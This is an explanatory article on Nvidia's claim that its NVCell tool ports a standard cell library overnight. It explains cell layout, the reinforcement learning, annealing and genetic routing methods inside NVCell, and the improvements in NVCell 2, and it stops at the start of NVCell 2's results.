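# Nvidia's overnight porting of standard cell libraries and the use of AI in chip design

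## What did Nvidia say, and why had the job taken months?

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run many of the largest AI models. Like other makers of large digital chips, it assembles them from standard cells, small circuit blocks (such as logic gates) that engineers lay out once and reuse. The full set of cells for one manufacturing process is called a cell library. When a company moves to a newer process, it has to port the library, which means redoing it so that the manufacturer can produce it. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that an AI program now ports Nvidia's library overnight.

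Dally spoke on stage with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose. PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised* quotes him most fully. Dally said Nvidia's library has about 2,500 to 3,000 cells, and porting it used to take eight people about ten months, or 80 person-months. A program based on reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, now does the job overnight on one GPU. Dally said the results were better than the human designs in cell size, power dissipation and delay, then added, a little more cautiously, "It matches or exceeds the human." Whether published results support that claim is a separate question. Dally also said that a GPU designed by AI from start to finish was still a long way off.

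According to NVIDIA (2026), the conference's keynote was on 16 March and the company's live coverage ran through 19 March. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, places Dally's conversation with Dean in the middle of the month. The part on chip design starts about 24 minutes into the video. Most of the news reports came in April. One that many others repeated, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, printed the program's name as "NB-Cell", apparently a mishearing of NVCell. PC Gamer and Computer Weekly use the correct name, as do Dally's slides for a 2023 talk, *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*, and the paper in which Nvidia's researchers described the tool, Ren, Fojtik and Khailany's *NVCell* (2021). Dally told Dean that Nvidia was up to "NVCell 2 or 3 now".

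At 80 person-months for 2,500 to 3,000 cells, each person completed an average of 31 to 38 cells a month, or one to two every working day, so the typical cell did not take long. But cells vary widely in size. An inverter, the simplest gate, has two transistors, while the storage cells that Nvidia researchers Ho and Ren (2024) used as test cases in *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* have 32 to 60 in a 2 nm process.

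### From transistor to cell library

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, determines whether current can flow between two others, the source and the drain. Chips use two kinds of transistor. An NMOS transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a PMOS transistor conducts when its gate voltage is low. Digital circuits treat a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0.

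A logic gate (not to be confused with a transistor's gate) is a handful of transistors whose output is a fixed logical function of its inputs. The example from here on is the two-input NAND gate, with inputs A and B and output Y. Y is 0 when A and B are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The gate needs only four transistors. Two PMOS transistors sit side by side, each able to connect Y to the power supply, and two NMOS transistors form a chain from Y down to ground. When A and B are both 1, both NMOS transistors conduct, neither PMOS transistor does, and Y drops to 0. When either input is 0, the chain is broken and at least one PMOS transistor pulls Y up to 1. Enough NAND gates wired together can compute any logical function, but a chip made only of them would waste a lot of space, so designers keep a larger set of parts.

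A standard cell is the finished drawing of one of these circuits, a set of shapes in layers of silicon and metal. Every cell in a library has the same height, with a power rail along one edge and a ground rail along the other, so that software can line the cells up in rows. Only the width varies, which is why Ren and colleagues give minimising it as the main objective of cell design. Engineers measure the height in tracks, where one track is the space a horizontal wire needs.

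Besides gates, a library contains flip-flops and latches, which store a bit. It offers the more common cells in several drive strengths, with larger transistors for outputs that must drive long wires or many other cells. A small library is workable. *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130 nm Developed by Students* (Castañeda, Recchioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 220 cells from a course at ETH Zurich, with inverters at up to 64 times the basic strength. The library that comes with the same manufacturing process has only 84 cells. Nvidia's library is more than ten times the size of the students' library.

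The extra cells can make a chip faster and smaller. In *Standard Cell Library Design and Optimization Methodology for ASAP7 PDK* (2018), Xu, Shah and colleagues at the chip designer Arm implemented the same small processor with a minimal library and with a richer one of the same cell height. At a target speed of 1 GHz, the version built from the minimal library missed its timing by 92 picoseconds. The version built from the richer library met the target, and its cells took up 15% less area. Such savings matter more in a GPU, because a small reduction in the width of a common cell is repeated everywhere the cell is used. Nvidia's GA100 chip has billions of standard cells, according to the slides of Halepete's Nvidia keynote, *Accelerating the Design of Next Generation Computing Systems with GPUs* (2022).

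### The stages of chip design

Cell libraries come into a longer sequence of work. Much of it runs on electronic design automation (EDA) software, and the stages overlap in practice, but the usual order is this:

1. Architecture. Engineers decide which blocks the chip will contain, how much memory it will have and how data will move around it.
2. RTL. Engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, a description of how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the clock and what happens to it on the way.
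3. Verification. Engineers establish that the design behaves as specified, by simulating it, running it on special hardware and proving properties of it mathematically. This goes on alongside the later stages, and Dally called it the "long pole" in the schedule.
4. Synthesis. Software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the connections between them, choosing each cell from the library.
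5. Placement. Engineers draw a floorplan that reserves areas for the large blocks and for the power supply. Software then gives every cell a position in a row and builds the tree of wires that distributes the clock signal.
6. Routing. Software draws the remaining wires, in a rough global pass and then a detailed one, as *Physical Design* (2024) describes.
7. Tape-out. After final checks, the company releases the finished layout to the manufacturer.

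Synthesis, placement and routing are slow even when everything they need is ready. Halepete's slides describe large GPUs split into hundreds of partitions with millions of cells in each; a single pass through these stages took days for one partition, and each tape-out needed many passes. None of the three stages can start on a new process without at least a preliminary library for it.

"Placement" and "routing" are also the names of two steps in designing a cell, in which engineers place transistors and draw the short wires between them. On the chip, software places whole cells and blocks and wires them together.

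### Porting one cell, step by step

A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology, with its own dimensions and rules. In 2022 Dally gave the example of moving from a 7 nm to a 5 nm technology. Designers have to redesign "many thousands" of cells, from AND gates to adders, under a very complex set of rules, he said in remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*. The NAND gate, with its four transistors, is the easiest example of what that involves.

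The work starts with a process design kit, a set of files from the manufacturer, which for Nvidia is usually the Taiwanese company TSMC. The kit contains electrical models of the transistors and design rules that restrict shapes to those the factory can print reliably, for example by setting a minimum wire width and a minimum gap between wires. The library team uses the kit to choose the height of its cells. Xu and colleagues used ASAP7, a research kit for an imaginary 7 nm process. They tried cell heights of 9 and 7.5 tracks, which are 324 and 270 nm at 36 nm per track.

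The next step is to choose the size of each transistor. In the 130 nm process at ETH Zurich, the students could set a transistor's width in fractions of a micrometre. In ASAP7, as in real processes of that generation, current flows through upright fins of silicon, and a designer can only add or remove whole fins. Xu and colleagues allowed each transistor in their smallest NAND gate either two or three fins. Only four of the sixteen combinations were possible, because neighbours that share a source or drain region must have the same number of fins. They simulated all four and kept the one whose output rose and fell most evenly. They built on these sizes for larger cells, and still did some tuning by hand.

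Then the designer places the PMOS transistors in one row and the NMOS transistors in another. In the NAND gate, the order "A, then B" works for both rows. The two transistors that A controls line up, so one vertical strip can serve as the gate terminal of both, and likewise for B. Within each row, the adjacent terminals of the two transistors are connected in the circuit, so the transistors can share the silicon there instead of needing a gap.

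For bigger circuits, Xu and colleagues used graph theory. They drew each connection point as a node and each transistor as an edge between two nodes. An Euler path, which runs along every edge exactly once, gives an order in which all neighbouring transistors can share silicon. If the same order works for both the PMOS and NMOS graphs, the cell is as compact as it can be. Many cells have no such path, so the designer has to insert breaks that make the cell wider. One of the compact arrangements for a multiplexer, a cell that selects one of two inputs, completely blocked an input pin, and the group had to choose a different order.

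Routing the NAND gate means drawing one wire that joins both PMOS transistors to the top of the NMOS chain to form the output Y. It also means connecting the transistors to the power and ground rails, and leaving a piece of exposed metal for each of A, B and Y so the chip's wiring can connect there later. Designers try to do all this in the lowest metal layers. Xu and colleagues allowed wires in the second layer but discouraged them, because the router that wires the whole chip can't use any space a cell takes up there.

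Two automatic tests follow. The design rule check (DRC) compares the drawn shapes with the manufacturer's rules and flags, for instance, a wire for Y that ends too close to the pin for A. The layout versus schematic (LVS) check reconstructs a circuit from the shapes and compares it with the intended one. It would catch a missing contact that left one of B's transistors unconnected, even if every shape followed the manufacturer's rules. Engineers call a layout "clean" if it passes both tests. If it fails, the designer redraws some wires, or moves the transistors if there is no room to redraw the wires.

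A clean layout describes only a cell's geometry, but the software that places cells on a chip also needs data on how fast each one is. An extraction program therefore calculates the stray resistance and capacitance of the wires, and a simulator includes those effects when it measures, for example, how long output Y takes to fall after input A rises and how much energy that uses. The results depend on how sharply the input changes and how much load the output drives, so this step, called characterisation, fills whole tables for each cell. The results also vary with temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing variation. When Castañeda and colleagues tested their library in a larger design, they checked typical transistors at 1.20 V and 25 °C, fast ones at 1.32 V and −40 °C, and slow ones at 1.08 V and 125 °C.

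Finally the team releases the cell as a bundle of files for other programs to read. The ETH Zurich course has its students produce the whole set:

| File | What it contains | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| LIB | Timing and power tables | Synthesis and timing analysis |
| LEF | The cell's outline and the positions of its pins | Placement and routing on the chip |
| Verilog | The cell's logical behaviour | Simulation of the design |
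| CDL | The list of transistors and connections | The LVS check |
| GDSII | The exact shapes in every layer | Final checks and manufacture |

Each student then had to build a small digital design around every new cell to make sure it worked with the rest of the software.

The course gives a rough idea of the labour involved when the process is old and forgiving. Nineteen students made 164 cells, mostly during one semester and alongside their other courses. They started with 39 finished cells, layout templates, and scripts for most of the software. Each student had to make at least six cells, and one made 46. The instructors at first inspected most of the cells themselves, but this took too much time, so they wrote scripts and extra DRC rules to do it.

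NVCell, as Ren and colleagues describe it, covers the middle of this sequence. It takes a list of transistors and connections, places the transistors, routes the connections, and passes the result to another program for checking. Dally did not say how the 80 person-months were divided among sizing, layout and characterisation.

### Why a layout cannot simply be shrunk

Shrinking an old layout by a single factor to suit a new process wastes space, because the dimensions set by the design rules do not all shrink by the same ratio. The factor has to satisfy the rule that shrinks least, so every other shape comes out larger than it needs to be.

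*ReLay* (2026) measured how bad this gets when moving layouts between two open processes, SkyWater's SKY130 and GlobalFoundries' GF180. One method enlarged everything by the smallest whole number that satisfied the new rules, which made the layouts two to three times as long on each side and four to nine times as large in area. The same difficulty exists for a 3 nm NAND gate, though the figures would differ because these were analog circuits on old processes and using whole numbers rounds the penalty up.

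Rules can also change in kind from one node to the next, which no scaling factor can account for. *AutoDRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of making the lowest wires. In some processes, the mask, a stencil for printing a layer, defines each piece of wire separately, and the rules limit how close the ends of two pieces may come. In others, the factory first lays down long unbroken lines and then cuts them using further masks, and the rules limit how close the cuts may come. The lines are too close together to print reliably in one go, so neighbouring tracks belong to different masks, called colours, and the spacing rules for cuts apply to each colour separately. One commercial process below 7 nm in the paper's tests used cuts on the lowest metal layer and separately printed wires on the two layers above it.

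In the NAND gate, a harmless gap between the wire for Y and the next wire on the same track becomes a cut, and whether that cut is legal depends on where other cuts of its colour fall. Designers who learned the old node have to learn this one afresh, and so do people who write layout software. According to Chen and colleagues, the main bottleneck in bringing layout programs to a new node is translating the design rules into a form the programs can use. People have to repeat that work whenever the manufacturer revises its rules.

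Meanwhile, there is less room for wires. Cells went from 12 tracks tall at 65 nm to 7.5 tracks at 14 nm, according to *Standard Cell Library Evaluation with Multiple lithography-compliant verification* (2018), and the chip-level router has had growing difficulty reaching their pins. Wiring space inside the cell shrinks faster than the cell's height because the power and ground rails still take up room. In the ASAP7 libraries, going from 9 tracks to 7.5 makes a cell 17% shorter but cuts the signal tracks in the first metal layer by 31%, from 8 to 5.5. Xu and colleagues found that complex cells at the lower height needed the second metal layer as well, and that their layouts were more prone to complicated design rule violations. Designers accept these problems because the shorter cells use less area and usually less power.

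The number of rules has grown too. *Constraining the Synopsys Pin Access Checker Utility* (2018) describes the growth with each generation as exponential but gives no count. Ren and colleagues stress that most of the new complexity comes from rules that link shapes which used to be independent, and this probably matters more to the person drawing the layout. Moving the wire for Y away from pin A may now break a rule about something on the next track, and fixing that may break another. A few of these chains are manageable in a four-transistor gate, but in a forty-transistor flip-flop they can be long.

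Some placements have no legal wiring, and it is hard to tell which ones before trying to wire them. Ho and Ren write that at 2 nm, spreading the transistors out makes a cell easier to wire but wider, while packing them tightly makes it narrower but perhaps impossible to wire. Early in a new node, there is also little previous work to learn from. Ho and Ren had 124 clean layouts at 2 nm to train a model on, compared with 512 at 5 nm.

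Xu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that people still did most of this work in industry, and that it became "extremely tedious" for a very large library. They suggested leaving out the cells that the synthesis software rarely uses. Nvidia instead kept a large library and automated the layout.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) repeatedly observes the state of some environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. It tries actions, at first more or less at random, and training makes those that led to a higher total reward more likely, without anyone showing it correct answers. Well-known early successes were Atari video games, where the state is the picture on the screen and the reward is the score. In 2022 Dally described repairing rule violations in a cell as a similar game. *Introduction to AI for Chip Design* (Ren, 2024), a set of slides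 from Nvidia's director of design automation research, gives a small example. The state is an image of the current layout, an action adds a piece of metal, and the reward is the number of violations that disappear. The layout starts with six violations. The first piece of metal removes none and earns 0, and the second and third each remove three and earn 3. Because training aims at the total reward, the agent can learn to make a move like the first one, which gains nothing by itself, if it makes the later gains possible. The method is also practical, according to Ren and colleagues, because a separate rule checker can count the violations after each move, so nobody has to rewrite the manufacturer's rules as equations for the agent.

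## How does NVCell lay out a cell?

NVCell uses reinforcement learning in both placement and routing, alongside search methods that chip designers have used for decades. Ren and colleagues described a first version in a 2020 workshop paper. In December 2021, Ren, Fojtik and Khailany presented a fuller version in an invited paper at the Design Automation Conference. This version can predict whether the wires will fit a given placement, and has a second, faster way to place transistors.

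The program draws a simplified layout on a grid whose columns correspond to transistor gates, so a cell's width is a whole number of columns. A separate program called Sticks checks the grid against the design rules and converts it into a full layout for Virtuoso, an editor made by the EDA company Cadence.

### Placing the transistors

NVCell stores a placement as three sequences: the PMOS transistors from left to right, the NMOS transistors in the row below, and the pins where the chip's wiring will connect. In a small example from Dally's 2023 slides, the PMOS sequence is 3, 4, gap, 1, 2 and the NMOS sequence is 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. PMOS transistor 3 sits above NMOS transistor 1, and NMOS transistor 2 has nothing above it. The program also records which transistors it has flipped to exchange source and drain.

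NVCell changes the vertical pairs and their order together, because the best pairs depend on the order. Many earlier programs chose the pairs first and ordered them afterwards. NVCell's main method is simulated annealing, a search technique named after the slow cooling of metal. The program makes a small random change to the placement and calculates a score, where lower is better. If the score goes down, it keeps the change. If the score goes up by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T, the "temperature", starts high and falls. Early on, the program accepts many changes that make the placement worse, so it can escape a placement that no single change would improve. By the end it accepts almost none. NVCell's schedule adjusts T automatically, so engineers don't have to tune it.

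The program can change a placement in three ways. A flip exchanges the source and drain of the chosen transistors, a swap exchanges transistors' positions, and a move puts them in a specific new position. Each can act on a run of neighbouring PMOS transistors, NMOS transistors or vertical pairs, and the program can also rearrange the pins. In the compact layout of the NAND gate, the two PMOS transistors share the silicon that connects to the output Y. Flipping one puts a power terminal next to a Y terminal. These can't share silicon, so the cell needs a gap and becomes wider.

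The cost is a weighted sum:

cost = a × width + b × routability estimate + c × violations of technology constraints

The weights a, b and c set trade-offs, such as how much extra width the program will accept to make a placement easier to wire. *NVCell 2* (Ho, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives a slightly different formula for the original system, with estimated wire length as the third term.

### Estimating whether the wires will fit

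Annealing tries too many placements for NVCell to wire each one, so the program quickly estimates whether the wiring would work. It draws one horizontal line for each net (a set of terminals that the circuit connects), from the net's leftmost terminal to its rightmost. It then counts the lines that pass each position along the cell and combines the maximum and average counts into one number.

In the compact placement of the NAND gate, for example, the two transistors controlled by input A are in one column and the two controlled by B are in another, so only Y needs a horizontal line. If the program swaps only the two NMOS transistors, A and B need horizontal lines too, and all three lines overlap in the middle of the cell.

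This estimate worked well in most cases, but Ren and colleagues found that some placements with good scores still failed. Those cells had enough tracks, but some terminals had no way up to M1, the lowest metal layer used for routing, and counting lines doesn't detect that.

They therefore trained a neural network to predict routability. Ho and colleagues list the network's eight inputs for each vertical pair of transistors in *Routability-Driven Standard Cell Layout in Advanced Nodes with Lattice Graph Routability Model*, the slides for a talk on the next version of NVCell. Four concern the connections on the left and right of the PMOS and NMOS transistors. The others are the numbers of nets on the gates, pins on each side, and nets that cross the gates. The network passes a filter along the cell, combining each pair's inputs with those of its neighbours, and keeps the strongest responses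 from anywhere in the cell. It then classifies the placement as routable, routable but with rule violations, or not routable.

To make training data, Ren and colleagues took 90% of the cells, generated 20 placements of each by annealing, and ran the router on all of them. They gave the router less computing time than usual, which sped up data collection and made the predictions pessimistic, since a longer search would have found wiring for some of the placements that failed. The network correctly classified over 92% of placements for cells outside the training set. With its help, NVCell found successful layouts for an additional 9.5% of cells.

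The network is slower than counting lines, so NVCell uses it only in the last steps of annealing, when the program is choosing among placements that are already fairly good.

### Placing transistors by reinforcement learning

Annealing starts from scratch for every cell and can take more than an hour on a complicated one. Ren and colleagues built a second placer that learns from other cells and takes seconds.

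The placer treats placement as a game that begins with an empty cell. It fills the cell one column per turn, from left to right, choosing a PMOS transistor, an NMOS transistor and a pin for each column. It can choose a dummy instead of any of these, which leaves a gap. The reward is the negative of the annealing cost, so a narrow cell that is easy to wire scores higher than a wide or congested one.

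To choose well, the placer has to take account of how the transistors connect. It represents the circuit as a graph in which each transistor and pin is a node, with edges between nodes that have terminals on the same net. A node's data include its type, its number of fins, and whether the placer has already placed or flipped it. An edge's data record which terminals it joins, such as a gate and a source. A graph neural network turns the data at each node *i* into a list of numbers, hᵢ, and then updates the list using the node's neighbours:

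h′ᵢ = Θhᵢ + Σⱼ hⱼ · m(eᵢⱼ)

Here Θ is a matrix that the network learns, and the sum runs over the neighbours *j* of node *i*. The term m is a learned function of eᵢⱼ, the data on the edge between them, so a neighbour's effect depends on the type of connection. In the NAND gate, an edge joins the gates of the two transistors that A controls, so each one's numbers come to depend on the other's.

The placer then multiplies each unplaced transistor's numbers by the corresponding numbers for the pair it placed last. Another small network converts the products into probabilities for the next choice. Ren and colleagues use multiplication because the next pair should be closely related to the previous one, as it is when neighbours share silicon.

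Ren and colleagues first trained the placer on placements produced by simulated annealing for 90% of the library, then tested it on the remaining 10%. It matched annealing's width on 84% of the test cells, and its cells were 1.3% wider on average. After they retrained it on individual circuits with reinforcement learning, the share of matches rose to 91% and the average excess width fell to 0.6%. Dally's 2023 slides put the share at 97%, without details of the test.

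This placer's advantage is therefore speed, with a small loss of quality. Dally's public descriptions make it sound more central than it is in the paper. In 2022, as PC Gamer reported, he said Nvidia was "using reinforcement learning to place the transistors". In the 2021 system, Ren and colleagues used annealing as the standard for judging the learned placer and as the source of its first training examples.

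### Generating candidate wirings

Once the transistors are in place, NVCell has to connect their terminals. It breaks each net into pairs of terminals and gives them to a maze router, a program that finds a path between two points on a grid. *An evolutionary method for automatic wire routing* (1994) describes the classic version, Lee's algorithm. The program works outward from one terminal, labeling each free square with its distance from the start. When it reaches the other terminal, it traces the labels back to draw the wire. This finds a shortest path around any obstacles, if one exists.

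The method's weakness is that it draws one wire at a time, and each finished wire is an obstacle for the next. A wire that takes the shortest path for input A may block the only path for output Y. The result therefore depends heavily on the order in which the method connects the pairs, and a cell with many pairs has too many possible orders to try them all.

NVCell handles this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines good ones and discards bad ones. Engineers had applied such algorithms to chip wiring long before NVCell. According to *Genetic channel routing*, their strength is that they can search fairly efficiently even when the only available knowledge is a way to score a solution. In NVCell, the "genes" are segments of wire, so a new candidate can inherit a group of segments that already fit together. Ren and colleagues call such a group a routing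 island.

The full procedure runs like this:

1. List all the pairs of terminals that need a connection.
2. Run the maze router several times, with the pairs in a different random order each time, to produce a first population of K candidate wirings.
3. Select two candidates as parents and combine wire segments from both.
4. Alter the result at random (a mutation).
5. Use the maze router to connect any pairs that the new candidate leaves open, again in random order.
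6. Run the reinforcement learning agent on the new candidate to repair rule violations, then count the violations that remain.
7. If there are none, output the wiring and stop.
8. Otherwise, repeat steps 3 to 7 until there are K new candidates.
9. Keep the best K from the old and new candidates together, and begin the next generation at step 3. Stop after a fixed number of generations.

"Best" in step 9 means highest fitness. Nvidia's patent application, as an examiner summarises it in Prosecution Insights' *Reinforcement driven standard cell placement*, defines this as the reciprocal of a weighted sum:

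fitness = 1 / (u × unrouted pairs + v × rule violations)

If both weights were 1, a candidate with one open connection and three violations would score 1/4, and a fully connected one with two violations would score 1/2. Because the agent repairs each candidate before scoring, one that starts with many violations can survive if they are easy to fix.

### Repairing rule violations

The agent repairs violations only on M1, where the rules are hardest to satisfy. The maze router can easily avoid violations on other layers as it draws the wires. The agent may add metal but not remove it. Adding metal can help because many violations depend on where a wire ends, and extending the wire moves its end.

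At each step the agent receives three maps of the M1 grid, one showing the existing wires, one showing the positions of the violations, and a mask that restricts where new metal can go. It then chooses the next square to fill. It receives a large positive reward when the number of violations falls and a small negative reward for every step, so its total reward is higher if it finishes in fewer steps.

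The following example is invented and uses a much simpler rule than any real process would. Three wires, P, Q and R, start at the left edge of a cell. The right-hand ends of wires on neighbouring tracks must either line up or be at least three columns apart. An x marks the square that the mask blocks, and a plus sign marks each square that the agent adds.

```
Before                        After
          1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8               1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
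track 1   P P P P . . . .     track 1   P P P P + + . .
track 2   Q Q Q Q Q . . .     track 2   Q Q Q Q Q + . .
track 3   R R R R R R x .     track 3   R R R R R R x .
```

At the start, P ends one column before Q, and Q ends one column before R, so there are two violations. Suppose that each violation removed adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.1.

| Step | Square added | Columns where P, Q and R end | Violations left | Reward |
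|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 4, 5, 6 | 2 | – |
| 1 | Q, column 6 | 4, 6, 6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | P, column 5 | 5, 6, 6 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | P, column 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0.9 |

The second step loses 0.1 but is necessary for the third. Extending Q too far, to column 7, would be worse, because Q would be far enough from P but out of line with R. The agent can't shorten Q, and it can't extend R because of the blocked square, so no later step could make the layout legal. In NVCell, the genetic algorithm would then have to supply a different wiring.

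Ren and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that trains two networks together. The policy network gives each available square a probability of being chosen next, and the value network estimates the total reward still to come. After a batch of attempts, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the estimate and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits each update so that a few lucky attempts don't change the agent's behaviour too much. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one moves outside a narrow band around 1, PPO stops rewarding changes that move it further in that direction.

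The networks also had to work for any number of nets and any cell width, though every cell in the library had the same height. Ren and colleagues used three layers of filters, each covering 3 by 3 squares, which the program applies across the whole grid. The same filters work for a wider cell because the program just applies them at more positions.

### Why reinforcement learning suits the repair step

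Ren and colleagues say the main advantage is that a separate rule checker supplies the reward. Solver-based layout programs need the rules as equations, which engineers have to rewrite for each new process. Somebody still has to program the checker, but a program that detects violations can be much simpler than equations that a solver can use to construct a legal layout.

Repair is also easier to learn than routing. Routing a long wire requires information from the whole cell, whereas an M1 violation involves only tracks within a certain distance of each other. Other researchers had trained agents to steer a wire square by square, or to choose the order in which to route the wires, mostly without considering rule violations. Ren and colleagues saw little point in teaching an agent what a maze router already does efficiently. *The Dawn of AI-Native EDA* (2024), a survey, notes that leaving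 violations to a later repair step simplifies routing and allows standard path-finding algorithms to be used.

Because violations are local, Ren and colleagues could train the agent on a single flip-flop, 19 columns wide. Each attempt began with a new maze routing of that flip-flop, with the nets in random order, which gave the agent many different patterns of violations to learn from. The trained agent then worked on all the other cells they tried, including a special flip-flop 35 columns wide. Retraining it on a particular cell could improve the results further.

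These tests all used one library on one process, so they are good evidence that the agent's training transfers between cells under the same rules, but porting a library means changing the rules. In the companion paper, *Standard Cell Routing with Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Algorithm*, Ren and Fojtik argue that the approach is "more adaptable to future technologies". This is plausible because engineers could train a new agent with a new checker, though an agent trained at 7 nm would not necessarily be able to repair a layout at 5 nm.

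### How much of NVCell is reinforcement learning?

Dally called NVCell "a program based on reinforcement learning", which is fair but leaves out most of its parts. For routing, Ho and colleagues use the maze router to make the connections, the reinforcement learning agent to fix rule violations, and the genetic algorithm to search for the wiring with the fewest violations and open connections. Placement uses annealing or a network that first learned from annealing. The routability predictor is a neural network trained on labelled examples rather than rewards.

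*Embracing Machine Learning in EDA* (Ren, 2022) presents the mixture of conventional algorithms and machine learning as a deliberate choice. Conventional algorithms are robust, need less training data and are easier to interpret, but they can oversimplify a complex problem. Machine learning can handle that complexity, but it relies heavily on data and makes little use of what engineers already know. Ren's example of "fine-grain integration" is NVCell's router, in which a learned component makes decisions repeatedly while a conventional algorithm runs.

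Nvidia has tried to patent a system that combines a learned placer, genetic routing and a learned repair agent. According to the text on Prosecution Insights, the US patent examiner rejected the claims under consideration in a first, non-final decision, calling the use of genetic algorithms with reinforcement learning a "longstanding practice" and citing work back to 1999. The decision supports the view that NVCell's contribution was to make known methods work together on a hard industrial problem, though it was a judgement about patent law and not about how well NVCell works.

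How much the repair agent adds is less clear. Ren and colleagues measured a 9.5% gain from the routability predictor, but there is no comparable figure for the agent because the 2020 and 2021 papers describe no run of the whole library without it. The papers show the agent removing violations from layouts that the genetic algorithm produced, but a longer genetic search might have found wirings without violations for some of those cells anyway.

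### Results, run times and hardware

Ren and colleagues compared NVCell's layouts with the existing cells in an industrial library for an unnamed "advanced" process. They used more than 1,000 single-row cells and counted a layout as a success if it was clean.

| | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a clean layout | over 75% | over 92% |
| Clean layouts narrower than the existing cell | 22% | 15% |
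| Clean layouts of the same width | 78% | about 83% |
| Clean layouts wider than the existing cell | none | under 2% |

The routability predictor could account for a little over half of the rise from 75% to 92%. The share of the library's cells that were narrower fell from about 16.5% in 2020 to about 13.8% in 2021, and Ren and colleagues don't explain why. Subtracting the wider cells from the 2021 total leaves about 90% of the library with a layout at least as narrow as the existing one.

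The narrower layouts saved between one and eight columns. Some of these savings may have been easy to find, since designers had not made every cell in the library as narrow as possible. But Ren and colleagues also report meaningful reductions in important arithmetic cells and flip-flops. The companion paper on routing describes a placement that people had judged impossible to wire. NVCell's router wired it, which made the cell 11% smaller. The 2020 and 2021 papers give no measurements of the cells' delay or power.

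NVCell took between a few seconds and a few minutes to lay out most cells, and a couple of hours for the largest. It ran on a server with several Intel Xeon processors, using up to 20 threads. The two reinforcement learning agents were trained on an Nvidia V100 GPU. NVCell was written in Python and Sticks in Perl, both fairly slow languages, and Ren and colleagues expected that rewriting them in C++ would make them much faster.

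Just under 8% of the single-row cells still had no clean layout at NVCell's target width. The program could complete some of them if allowed to make them wider. The test excluded cells that span more than one row because Sticks could not yet handle them.

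## How did later versions handle the cells that NVCell could not?

In March 2023, an Nvidia team led by Chia-Tung Ho published NVCell 2, which they built to handle cells that the original program could not. They tested it on 94 such cells from a 5 nm library. The cells had between 14 and 114 transistors, and more than half were flip-flops. The team found that the original NVCell could connect all the terminals in only 14 of the 94 cells, and none of those layouts was clean.

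Many of the original program's placements had no legal wiring, so a better router alone would not have been enough. NVCell 2 keeps the simulated annealing, maze router, genetic algorithm and repair agent. It adds two ways to judge a placement and has the router set the positions of the cell's pins.

### Counting contacts in a small area

The first addition, the pin-density-aware (PDA) congestion metric, identifies spots where too many transistors need a connection to the metal above. For a window a few columns wide, it adds the number of contacts needed inside the window to the number of nets that have to cross it without connecting to anything in it. A contact is a vertical connection from a transistor to M0, the lowest metal layer in this process.

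Power and ground terminals don't need a contact. Neither does silicon that two neighbouring transistors share if it connects to nothing else, such as the point where the NAND gate's two NMOS transistors meet.

Ho and colleagues work through the count for a cell with 26 transistors. In one window, six nets each need a contact. The only nets that cross the window are among those six, so the total is 6 + 0 = 6. In a second window, six nets again need contacts, but two others pass through to connect transistors on either side. The total is 6 + 2 = 8, so this window is more likely to cause trouble.

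The program can score a whole placement by its highest window total, the average of all the totals, or the average of the few highest. Annealing then favours placements that spread the contacts more evenly.

### Predicting where the wiring will fail

Because a window count leaves out the rest of the cell, Ho and colleagues trained a graph neural network on what they call a lattice graph of the whole placement. Its nodes are the transistor terminals at their positions on the grid, the possible pin positions on a layer above, and the nets. Edges join neighbouring positions, and they also join each net to its terminals and to every position in the rectangle around them, where its wires could run. For each column of the cell, the network predicts how congested the wiring will be and how likely it is to fail.

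To make training data, they ran the router on placements and recorded the columns where a connection was missing. They then spread each failure over the columns nearby:

P_k = r_k × Σ e^(−(k − u)² / 2σ²)

P_k is the failure value for column k, and the sum runs over every column u with a missing connection. The term r_k is the share of the horizontal tracks in column k that wires already occupy, and σ sets how far a failure spreads. Suppose the only failure is in column 10, σ is one column, and wires fill four of the five tracks in column 11. Column 11 then gets 0.8 × e^(−1/2), or about 0.49. Column 13, if it is equally full, gets only about 0.01. A final step smooths the values.

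To score a new placement, NVCell 2 multiplies each column's predicted failure value by the density of transistor terminals there, which indicates how hard the terminals will be to reach. It separately multiplies the failure value by the predicted congestion, which indicates how hard it will be to get a wire across. It then averages the highest few results of each kind and adds the two averages to get the score, R.

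The annealing now minimises this cost:

cost = w_a × CW + w_m × WL + w_pda × P + w_pred × R

CW is the cell's width, WL is the estimated length of its wires, P is the PDA score for the whole cell, and R is the neural network's score. The four w terms are weights, as in the original cost function. NVCell 2 searches for good weights automatically, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next weights to try. Each trial includes placement, routing and repair. According to the slides that Ho and colleagues presented with the paper, this search found a layout for one flip-flop that was 33 grid units wide, compared with 42 for the existing cell.

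Both scores are good predictors of how a placement will turn out. Among placements that the router could not finish, the correlation with the extent of the failure was 0.85 for R and 0.84 for the PDA score. It was only 0.80 for average congestion, which the program has to run the router to measure.

### Letting the router choose the pins

The original NVCell chose pin positions during placement, before drawing any wires. If a pin was in an awkward place, the router had to work around it.

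NVCell 2 adds an imaginary point to the routing grid for each net that needs a pin. One-way links lead to this point from every grid position where the pin could go, and the router treats the point as one more terminal to connect. The path can reach the point only through the pin layer, so the pin goes where the path crosses that layer. The maze router needs no other change, and the same technique works with other path-finding methods.

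### What the changes achieved

Ho and colleagues switched on the three changes one after another and ran all 94 cells each time.

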